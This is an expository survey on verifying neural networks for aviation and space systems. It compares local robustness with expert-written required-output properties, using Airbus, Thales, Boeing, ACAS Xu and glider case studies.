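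Some useful properties fall outside this class. Radiation in space can flip bits in the memory that holds a network's weights, and an engineer might want to prove that the output stays safe for every weight error up to some size. The weights and inputs are then both unknown, and the network multiplies them together, so the problem can't be expressed in the linear arithmetic that these verifiers use. Wurm shows that deciding whether any such error can cause an unsafe output is complete for ∃ℝ, a complexity class at least as hard as NP, even if the network contains no ReLU units.

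According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), verifying a network remains NP-hard when its numbers are stored with few bits, as avionics hardware may require, and becomes even harder if the property can refer to individual bits.

None of this proves that verification must take exponential time. Arguments that it must usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c above zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, cites the hypothesis as a source of lower bounds on running time. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 by releasing an algorithm that beats this limit, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential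 Time Refutation* (2026) that the lower bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they would need new proofs.

The refutation does not make verifiers faster. The new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives, and Fortnow notes that it does not help with other famous NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT would probably have the same effect. Even for 3-SAT the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, so a fast method for every ReLU network remains possible in principle.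 The time needed to verify a particular aircraft network depends less on the complexity class than on how many ReLU units stay uncertain over the region in the precondition.

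## The case for local robustness

A verifier works fastest when the precondition describes a small region, because few ReLU units can change sign within it. Local robustness uses only small regions, each containing the inputs close to one chosen input, usually from the test data. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property, and fast verification is probably one reason.

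Supporters of local robustness in aviation point to sensor noise. Two readings of the same situation, taken a moment apart, differ slightly, and a network whose advice flips between them is of little use to a pilot. EASA's stability objective, LM-12, calls for checks against this kind of noise in nominal cases and at the edges and corners of the operational design domain (ODD). A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, similarly defines stability as an unchanged output under specified disturbances of the input. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* lists stability and robustness among the properties formal methods can assess, and the project posed queries about both on its network for estimating component wear.

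Local robustness is also easy to specify. An engineer needs a recorded input, a maximum distance from that input and a tolerance on the output. Because the engineer doesn't have to define correct behaviour for all inputs, the property can be used even for neural networks that process camera images.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) adds that training can introduce unintended behaviour, which code coverage can't reveal. Cofer names three kinds of evidence that can reveal it: generalisation for inputs between the training points, stability for small disturbances around those points, and robustness for inputs near the boundary of the ODD. Local robustness proofs mainly supply the evidence on stability.

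### Same class, similar output, limited slope

For a classifier f and a chosen input x0, local robustness states that

for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x0)

where class(x) is the class with the highest score. The distance ‖x − x0‖ is usually the largest change in any single input, so the region is a box in which every input can move by up to ε at the same time. For a numerical estimator, the postcondition becomes

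‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest permitted change in the output. Both versions suit ordinary verifiers, because f(x0) is a constant that the engineer finds by running the network once.

Classifiers also output numerical scores, so an engineer could apply either definition to them. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls the first classification robustness and the second standard robustness, and shows that neither implies the other. Suppose a network gives a 51% probability that a handwritten digit is a 7. If a small disturbance lowers this to 49% and the answer becomes 9, the class has changed but the output has moved by only 2 percentage points. If the disturbance instead raises the probability to 91%, the class is the same but the output has moved by 40 points. With δ set at 5 points, the first case satisfies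 only standard robustness and the second satisfies only classification robustness. The right choice depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses the output. Software that acts only on the top-ranked advisory needs classification robustness, while software that compares a probability with a threshold needs some version of standard robustness.

Lipschitz robustness limits the slope:

‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x0‖

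Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, but the converse fails. For example, a fuel estimator's output might jump by 4 kilograms when a sensor voltage rises by 0.001 volts from x0, and be flat everywhere else. With ε = 0.1 volts and δ = 5 kilograms, standard robustness holds. A Lipschitz constant of 50 kilograms per volt allows the same 5-kilogram change at the edge of the region, but only 0.05 kilograms over 0.001 volts, so Lipschitz robustness fails for that constant. The jump would hardly matter on a fuel gauge, but it could upset a controller that reacts to the rate of change. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz robust for some L, since it has finitely many linear pieces, but that L may be too large to be useful.

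Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 30 units, to recognise clothing and traffic signs. They used Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to check the networks on 200 test images at ε = 0.1. The ordinary clothing network had classification robustness on 1.5% of images and standard robustness on 0.5%. A network trained to limit its slope had classification robustness on 34% and standard robustness on 100%. No network satisfied the Lipschitz condition on any image. Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for the stronger property and verify the weaker one. The 100% figure is slightly inflated, because the standard test allowed an output change of δ = 10, ten times the limit targeted in training (L = 10, which allows a change of 1 at this ε).

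### One point or every point

All these definitions concern a single input x0. The global form applies the same condition to every pair of inputs in the domain that lie within ε of each other. This is reasonable for an estimator. The fuel comparator y = |x1 − x2| satisfies it everywhere, because changing both readings by up to ε changes y by at most 2ε. No useful classifier can satisfy it. If a sequence of inputs leads from one class to another in steps shorter than ε, the class must change at some step, and the two inputs on either side of that step violate the condition.

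A Lipschitz constant for the whole domain gives a local robustness guarantee at each input. If no score changes by more than L times the distance moved, the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most 2L per unit of distance, so the class cannot change within a radius of gap/(2L). With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and L = 3, the radius is 0.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys networks built to have such a bound, which guarantees a radius at each input without running a verifier. The nearest actual change of class may be much further away than this radius.

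### Choosing the distance

EASA says the size of the disturbance should be representative of the ODD. An engineer can take each sensor's error in physical units and rescale it the same way as the network's inputs. If a range sensor is accurate to 30 metres and the software divides range by 15,000 metres, the range input can move by 0.002 either way. A bearing accurate to 2 degrees, divided by 360, can move by 0.0056. The region should then be a box with a different width for each input, because a single ε would be right only if every sensor had the same error relative to its scale.

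A single ε makes even less sense if the inputs aren't rescaled. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a controller for a centimetre-scale glider modelled on a winged seed. One of its inputs, the pitch angle, runs from −0.93 to −0.07, and another, horizontal position, from 0.48 to 41.7. An ε of 0.1 would be 12% of the first range and 0.2% of the second, so they rescaled all the inputs to between 0 and 1. At the strictest setting they tried, the share of training points with a proof of robustness fell from 96.1% at ε = 0.0001 to 17.0% at ε = 0.001. The larger region explains only part of this drop, because they also set the permitted output change to a constant divided by ε. The tolerance therefore became ten times tighter as the region became ten times wider, whereas under a Lipschitz bound it would have become ten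 times looser.

Manufacturers often state sensor noise as a standard deviation, and Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off. Three standard deviations either way cover 99.7% of the noise on one input. The Airbus network described below has 216 inputs. If the noise on each is independent, all of them stay within three standard deviations only 56% of the time. Raising this to 99.7% takes a cut-off of about 4.4 standard deviations, and the network is harder to verify over this wider range of inputs.

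### Stress on an aircraft part

Airlines replace structural parts on schedules that assume the worst flight history in the fleet. Simulating the stresses on each aircraft would allow tailored maintenance, but the simulation is too slow for routine use, so Airbus trained neural networks to replace it. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, verified research prototypes with 216 load inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and 81 stress outputs. They argue that the networks should be locally robust because, physically, equivalent loads should cause equivalent stresses.

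Each load could vary by 5% of its own value. An output of 10 or less was allowed to change by at most 1 in either direction, and a larger output by at most 5%. Plotted against the predicted stress, the permitted band looks like a bow tie. Structural engineers supplied the limits. A test point passed only if all 81 outputs stayed within their bands.

Airbus had previously sampled the neighbourhood of each point at random, which cannot cover a box with 2^216 corners. The new procedure starts with an attack that follows the network's gradient for 20 steps to try to push each output above or below its band. Where the attack fails, linear relaxation (CROWN) tries to prove that the outputs stay within their bands, and a mixed-integer solver decides the remaining cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 test points and two networks, one trained for 2 passes through the data and one for 500.

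| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by linear relaxation | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the mixed-integer solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the mixed-integer solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Verification gave an answer for every point, and the simple attack found every failure. For the second network, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds. The extra training made the network slower to verify without making it more stable.

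It is less clear that 45% of the points are really unsafe. The band narrows abruptly at 10, so a prediction of 10 can move by 1 but a prediction of 11 can move by only 0.55. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples above 10. Even a perfect model could break a 5% limit when loads oppose each other. If one load contributes 100 units of stress and another takes away 80, the total is 20. Raising the first by 5% and lowering the second by 5% makes the total 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 45%. Running the original simulation on the counterexamples would show how many arise this way. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits. The 5% change in the inputs also scales with the load, so an input near zero hardly moves, whereas many real sensors have a fixed minimum error.

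Airbus then trained for stability. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) reports that about 40% of the outputs cause the problem. For five of these outputs, the team added the verifier's bounds to the training objective, and the attack's success rate fell by 5–10%.

### Friction faults in a satellite

Nobody can repair a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it, so early warning of a fault is valuable. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, examines software that detects four kinds of friction fault from the wheel's speed and estimated friction. Conventional code turns the measurements into histograms of sudden friction changes. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, then classify two of the faults, called C and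 D, as absent or at one of three levels of urgency.

The disturbances, chosen in discussions with domain experts, were Gaussian, uniform and Poisson noise, a slow drift, missing data and a change of scale. These affect the raw measurements, but Marabou needs a box around the network's input, which is a histogram that conventional code computes from the measurements. No tool could compute how that code transforms a whole set of measurements, so Longuet and colleagues disturbed each recording 10 times, computed the 10 histograms and used the lowest and highest value in each bin as the limits of the box. Marabou then searched the box for a histogram that the network would assign to a different class, with one query for each of the three other classes.

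Marabou's answer is exact for every histogram in the box, but Longuet and colleagues built the box from sampled disturbances, so another burst of the same noise could produce a histogram outside it. The box also contains histograms that no noise would produce, so some counterexamples may never occur. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and found that using 100 disturbances instead of 10 widened the box by only about 2%. This is good experimental evidence that the box covers the sensor's noise, but it isn't a proof.

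Longuet and colleagues chart the share proved robust for each class and disturbance instead of giving a total, and report no run times. Each query had only 13 constraints on 60 variables, which is easy for Marabou to solve. The networks withstood uniform noise better than Gaussian noise, and Poisson noise was the hardest. Removing up to half of the data made little difference for most classes, but a change of scale above 2% often changed the answer. In one case, Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude was enough for Marabou to find a level-1 fault that the network classified as level 2. Such a mistake matters less than missing the fault. When they counted only confusion between a fault and no fault, the proved shares rose, but under strong Poisson noise, missed faults were still possible in up to 100% of the faulty recordings.

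### Boeing's object detector

Local robustness is much harder to verify for camera networks because they have many inputs. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) applied Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London, to two Boeing systems. One was an image classifier with about 100,000 units and 195,075 input values (255 × 255 pixels in three colours). Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, and it labels an object as novel when neither class's score reaches its threshold. Venus translates the whole problem into a mixed-integer program. It could not do this efficiently for a network of this size until the team used the fact that each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer.

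The team picked 20 correctly classified images at random and allowed two hours for each query.

| ε | Proved | Refuted | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (2,500 s on average) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 (2,720 s) | 2 (4,850 s) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (4,200 s) | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit camera can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. The distance at which Venus proved all 20 images robust is then a fortieth of that. At 0.01, or two and a half times the smallest change, it proved none and found counterexamples for 10, including a vehicle that the network reported as a novel object. Verifiers have become much faster since 2021, but a faster one would only have settled the other 10 images, and those with counterexamples would still fail.

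### Robust but wrong

A network that gives the same output for every input has perfect local robustness. Less extreme cases arise in practice, and Ducoffe distinguishes models that are "stable but not accurate" from those that are both. Boeing's classifier had an overall error rate of 30%, and the verification covered only images it classified correctly.

One reply is to compare the outputs with the true value. For a classifier, every input in the box must receive the correct class of x0. For an estimator, f(x) must stay within δ of the true value y rather than of the prediction f(x0). Suppose the true stress is 100, the network predicts 104, and its outputs over the box run from 101 to 107. With δ = 5, these outputs pass the check against the prediction, which allows 99 to 109, but fail the check against the true value, which allows 95 to 105.

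Casadio and colleagues argue against using the true value in training, because a robustness penalty would then also apply to a network whose output is stable but wrong, and the developer could no longer weight robustness and accuracy separately. This objection is reasonable for training but weaker for a finished network, where a single proof of both properties is more useful to a certification authority. If the proof fails, running the network on x0 shows whether it was already wrong there. The proof additionally requires only a correct answer for each test point, which test data normally include.

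### Where the answer should change

Comparing the network's output with the true value at x0 assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the box, which isn't so near a real decision boundary. Suppose a classifier must warn the crew when fuel drops below 200 kilograms, and the sensor is accurate to 5 kilograms. At a reading of 203, the box runs from 198 to 208, so a perfect classifier gives different answers within the box and fails the property. Casadio and colleagues point out that classification robustness assumes the data lie away from such boundaries. If two test points with different correct classes are closer than 2ε, their boxes overlap and no network can satisfy the property at both points.

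This problem seems to have arisen with Boeing's second system. Its network estimates the probability that a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground, and the system rejects the landing if the estimate reaches 0.75. The network has eight inputs (the position, heading and speed of each) and two hidden layers of 128 units, and each Venus query took under a second. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 50 safe situations and found no counterexamples near them. For 50 situations that led to a collision, they found 2 counterexamples at ε = 0.05 and 5 at ε = 1.5. They suspect that the larger boxes contained situations with no collision to avoid. When they disturbed one input at a time, the other vehicle's speed produced three counterexamples and each of the other inputs produced one. The result for speed makes sense because a slower vehicle might not reach the runway in time to collide.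 The network's output may therefore be correct for some of these counterexamples.

An engineer can exclude a zone around each known boundary. In the fuel example, the property would apply only to test readings more than 5 kilograms from the threshold. At 206 kilograms, the box runs from 201 to 211, and the answer should be the same throughout. Inside the zone, the engineer can set a weaker requirement, such as allowing neighbouring levels of urgency but never "no fault" for a serious fault. This solution is sound, but the property loses some of its appeal because someone now has to know where the correct answer changes.

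When nobody knows where the class should change, the network's own confidence can be used to decide where changes are allowed. Cordeiro and colleagues describe confidence-based robustness, a global property that allows the class to change only close to the network's decision boundary. In one form, the class must stay the same within ε of every input where the network's confidence exceeds a stated level. A network that never reaches that level would satisfy the property trivially, so the developer also needs evidence that the network is confident and correct on most ordinary inputs. The property also would not reveal a decision boundary that is in the wrong place.

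### Beyond the test points

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers a finite number of points and does not prove robustness over a continuous domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) attributes such limits to the amount of computation exact verification requires, which in practice confines it to bounded local regions. Cordeiro and colleagues give a reason to accept local verification for some networks. The inputs that occur in operation usually form a small part of the possible inputs, and nobody can define that part mathematically, so small regions around recorded data are a common approximation. The recordings limit how good this approximation can be. Two separate problems are how much of the ODD these regions cover and how retraining affects the results. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share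 of inputs with provable local robustness varies greatly between networks whose training differs only in its random starting point.

Longuet and colleagues tried to replace the many small boxes with a few large regions. They looked for simple limits on a histogram that would guarantee its class, and found them for three of the four grades of fault C, but not for level 2 or for any grade of fault D. For example, a histogram always receives level 1 if it stays below a stated ceiling in every bin and its weighted sum (each bin's value times its position) lies between 1.32 and 1.83. These limits left out 11% of the recorded level-1 histograms, while the limits for level 3 left out no recorded level-3 histograms. To find the limits, the team had to study and describe what each fault looks like, which an engineer can avoid by using local robustness around single points.

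## The case for required outputs in collision avoidance

People who favour required-output properties think the main purpose of verification is to describe correct behaviour. In their view, a property is worth verifying if it restates a safety requirement that an expert would recognise, such as "never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching". The requirement applies whatever the training data contain. If the data include few close encounters, or the wrong advice for some of them, a network can learn the wrong advice and still be locally robust around every test point. A required-output property can expose the mistake because an expert sets the acceptable outputs independently of the data. The property also traces directly to a requirement, as EASA asks in objective LM-10.

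Cordeiro and colleagues call these properties domain-specific. Their example is the collision avoidance software ACAS Xu, whose properties were written by the engineers who designed it. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such properties suit networks that control vehicles. First, the inputs are sensor readings with a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation by setting limits on them. Second, engineers want to leave the network some freedom, so they mostly forbid unsafe actions instead of prescribing one correct action. If an intruder is dangerously close, the requirement is "do not advise clear of conflict", and advising any of the turns satisfies it.

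### The ACAS Xu prototype

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns the crew of a possible mid-air collision. The designers of ACAS X, its next-generation counterpart, derive the alerting rules from an optimisation that reduces collision risk while limiting unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that ACAS Xu's developers stored the rules in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and worried that certified avionics would not have enough memory for it. They first tried replacing the table with a single neural network, then switched to 45 smaller ones, which give answers faster and together need less than 3 megabytes.

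Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Angles increase anticlockwise, so a positive θ means that the intruder is on the left. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers rounded τ to one of nine (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds). Each of the 45 combinations has its own network, with six hidden layers, 300 ReLU units in total and about 13,000 parameters.

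The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Most classifiers choose the highest score, so an engineer who copies a query from an image benchmark without reversing the comparisons will check the wrong requirement.

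Developers had tested earlier versions of the logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for the networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs and could give bad advice for inputs between the simulated ones.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues aimed to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, give consistent advice within each region, and do not advise strong turns when τ is large. The table gives the exact limits from the paper's appendix, using π for 3.141592 and COC for clear of conflict. Any input a row does not mention can take any value the network accepts.

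| No. | Meaning | Input region | Required output | Networks checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the COC score stays below a limit | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | 45 |
| 2 | In the same situation, COC is never the worst advisory | As for property 1 | COC score is not the highest | 36 (all whose previous advisory was a turn) |
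| 3 | No COC if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest | 42 (all except previous COC with τ of 60, 80 or 100) |
| 4 | No COC if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score is not the lowest | 42 (as for property 3) |
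| 5 | Strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | 1 (previous COC, τ = 0) |
| 6 | COC if the intruder is far enough away | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | 1 (previous COC, τ = 0) |
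| 7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | 1 (previous COC, τ = 100) |
| 8 | COC or a continued weak left if vertical separation is large | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | 1 (previous weak left, τ = 100) |
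| 9 | Strong left if an intruder is nearby, even after a weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | 1 (previous weak right, τ = 5) |
| 10 | COC for a faraway intruder | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | 1 (previous strong left, τ = 20) |

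Only property 1 limits the value of a score. The other nine compare scores, so they concern how the network ranks the advisories.

### From the properties to solver constraints

The limit of 55,947.691 feet in property 1 looks oddly precise because it is a round number on the network's own scale. The files distributed with the networks contain the average and range for rescaling each input. For the three inputs that property 1 limits, the calculation is

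(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6

(1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.45

(60 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.45

The remaining limits come from the range of each input. The greatest distance, 60,760 feet, becomes about 0.680. The highest own speed becomes 0.5 and the lowest intruder speed −0.5. The two angles can take any value, and dividing them by 2π gives −0.5 to 0.5. The score has its own constants, so the limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.519) / 373.95, or about 3.991. The engineer then reverses the postcondition and asks for a point with

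0.6 ≤ x_ρ ≤ 0.680

−0.5 ≤ x_θ ≤ 0.5

−0.5 ≤ x_ψ ≤ 0.5

0.45 ≤ x_own ≤ 0.5

−0.5 ≤ x_int ≤ −0.45

y_COC > 3.991

The solver also needs a description of the network. Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect each layer to the next, and 300 ReLU rules, one per unit, connect each unit's input to its output.

Property 3 needs the same rescaling for its inputs, which puts the distance between −0.3035 and −0.2986, for example. The scores need none, because all five use the same constants and their order does not change. The requirement is that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score, so a counterexample is a point where it does:

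y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR

where the subscripts stand for weak and strong turns to the left and right. All four comparisons must hold at the same point, so one search is enough.

Properties 5 and 6 each require one specific advisory, so the negation of Property 5 splits into four searches. Property 6 needs eight because its region has two separate parts, to the left and right of the aircraft. Forbidding one unsafe advisory therefore produces a simpler query than requiring the correct one, which fits Flinkow and colleagues' preference for properties that forbid outputs.

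### What Reluplex proved in 2017

General-purpose solvers could verify very little about these networks. Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and the optimisation solver Gurobi eight easy queries, each about whether one score could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours. Two of the SMT solvers answered two queries each, the other two answered none, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one of them.

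The ten properties were much harder. The hours below are totals over all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Proved | Violated | No answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
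| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness.

They also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one network. Three points were robust to a change of 0.1 in every input, and the proofs took between 14 minutes and four hours each. The other two had counterexamples within 0.05. Property 4 took about five minutes per network. A robustness query is therefore not always faster to check than a required output, since the time depends on the size of the region and on the network.

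Katz and colleagues responded differently to the two properties that failed. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the team said retraining would address it. For property 2, the team decided the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away.

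That decision may well be right, since an aircraft that keeps changing course is also a hazard. But experts wrote a requirement, 35 of 36 networks violated it, and the experts then withdrew it. In a certification project, they would have to record and justify the change. This weakens the claim that expert requirements are a fixed standard for judging a network, but it also suggests that trying to prove a property is a good way to find out whether the experts meant it.

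### The same test in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, still uses the 45 networks and ten properties. It checks properties 1 to 4 on every network and the other six on one network each, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds per instance in 2026, chosen to keep the total under six hours.

α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 include all five cases that Reluplex could not settle, and property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A fourth tool, CORA, solved all but two instances. A deliberately simple baseline, which tries an attack and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 92.

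The 47 violations don't mean that a quarter of the safety requirements fail. Most are probably violations of property 2, since Reluplex had already found 35 of those. The competition also applies properties 3 and 4 to the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. Those networks handle cases where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" may be the right advice there even if the intruder is directly ahead.

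Three tools have perfect scores on the benchmark, so it no longer separates the best ones. One response has been to make the networks artificially harder to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter, which was used to create another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLU units stay uncertain while its outputs remain the same. Some of the instances it starts from are ACAS Xu instances. This is useful for comparing verifiers but adds no knowledge about collision avoidance.

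### A glider that should follow a line

ACAS Xu chooses from a short list of advisories, but a controller that outputs a number needs a different kind of requirement. A useful one can be hard to write, as the seed-shaped glider studied by Kessler and colleagues shows. The glider steers by shifting its centre of mass, and it should descend along the line h = −x, where x is horizontal position and h is height. Every half second, a network with only 11 ReLU units takes in x, h, the pitch angle, the pitch rate and two velocities, and outputs the new position of the centre of mass. Kessler and colleagues trained the network to imitate a conventional controller in nine simulated flights.

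Ideally, they would have proved that after some time the glider always stays within a distance d of the line. No available tool could do this, because the flight has no fixed end and the aerodynamic equations are too complex. They therefore wrote requirements on single outputs. An output above 0.187 pitches the glider down and an output below it pitches the glider up, which gives

1. if h + x ≥ d (above the line), the output is at least 0.187;
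2. if h + x ≤ −d (below the line), the output is at most 0.187;
3. if the glider is within d of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19;
4. if the glider is above the line by at most d, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187.

These preconditions relate two inputs to each other, so they can't be expressed as a box. Many verifiers accept only boxes, but Marabou accepts any linear constraint. Kessler and colleagues wrote the requirements in the Vehicle language, used Vehicle to translate them for Marabou, and looked for the smallest d at which each proof succeeded.

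For the ordinary network, the first requirement needed d = 46 and the second d = 42. At every distance, the third failed and the fourth held. Kessler and colleagues conclude that a guarantee this loose is useless in practice. Flinkow and colleagues, who worked with the same glider, list input ranges of 0.48 to 41.71 metres for x and −41.68 to 4.20 metres for h, which put the glider at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. If the proofs used those ranges, the guarantee is even weaker, because the first two requirements hold only because no allowed input satisfies their preconditions.

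Two changes to the training improved the result for the first requirement but did not change it for the second. Standard adversarial training is designed for classifiers, so Kessler and colleagues adapted it to a numerical output. For each training point, an attack searches for the worst nearby input, and the training program adds a penalty for the steepest slope found. This lowered d from 46 to 30. A method that directly penalises violations of the requirements lowered it to 27.

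The direct method, as Flinkow and colleagues explain it, turns the postcondition into a penalty. For example, "the output is at least 0.187" can become max(0, 0.187 − output), which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the violation. The training program searches the precondition's region for the input with the largest penalty, then adjusts the weights to reduce both that penalty and the ordinary prediction error. Because the method can search only boxes, Flinkow and colleagues replaced the slanted regions with a box for each training point.

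In their experiments with a larger network, the share of attacks that failed to break the first requirement rose from 34% to 98%, and for the third requirement it rose from 0% to 95%. These results do not prove that the network always satisfies either requirement. The typical prediction error also rose, from about 3% of the output's range to 6% and 9% respectively. If the original controller sometimes breaks a requirement, a network that satisfies the requirement has to depart from the training data, which could explain some of the added error. An engineer must then decide whether the requirement or the training data is wrong.

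Proving all four requirements would not show whether the glider reaches the line. Kessler and colleagues tested this separately with CORA, which can also calculate every path the glider could take from a set of starting points. They varied only the starting height and checked whether the glider would be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds. The ordinary network failed and the adversarially trained one passed, though some calculations took more than eight hours. For this glider, the result is more informative than any of the proofs about single outputs.

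### Objections to the ACAS Xu evidence

The ACAS Xu networks are an early prototype that never entered service. Their developers have not released the training data, so outside researchers cannot check whether retraining would fix the failure of property 8. Verifier developers have also had nine years to tune their tools to the same 45 networks. These are good reasons not to treat the competition results as evidence about a certified system. They matter less for the method, because a network with five physical inputs and a few hundred units is a realistic size for an avionics function, and turning a requirement into a query would take the same steps for a network in service.

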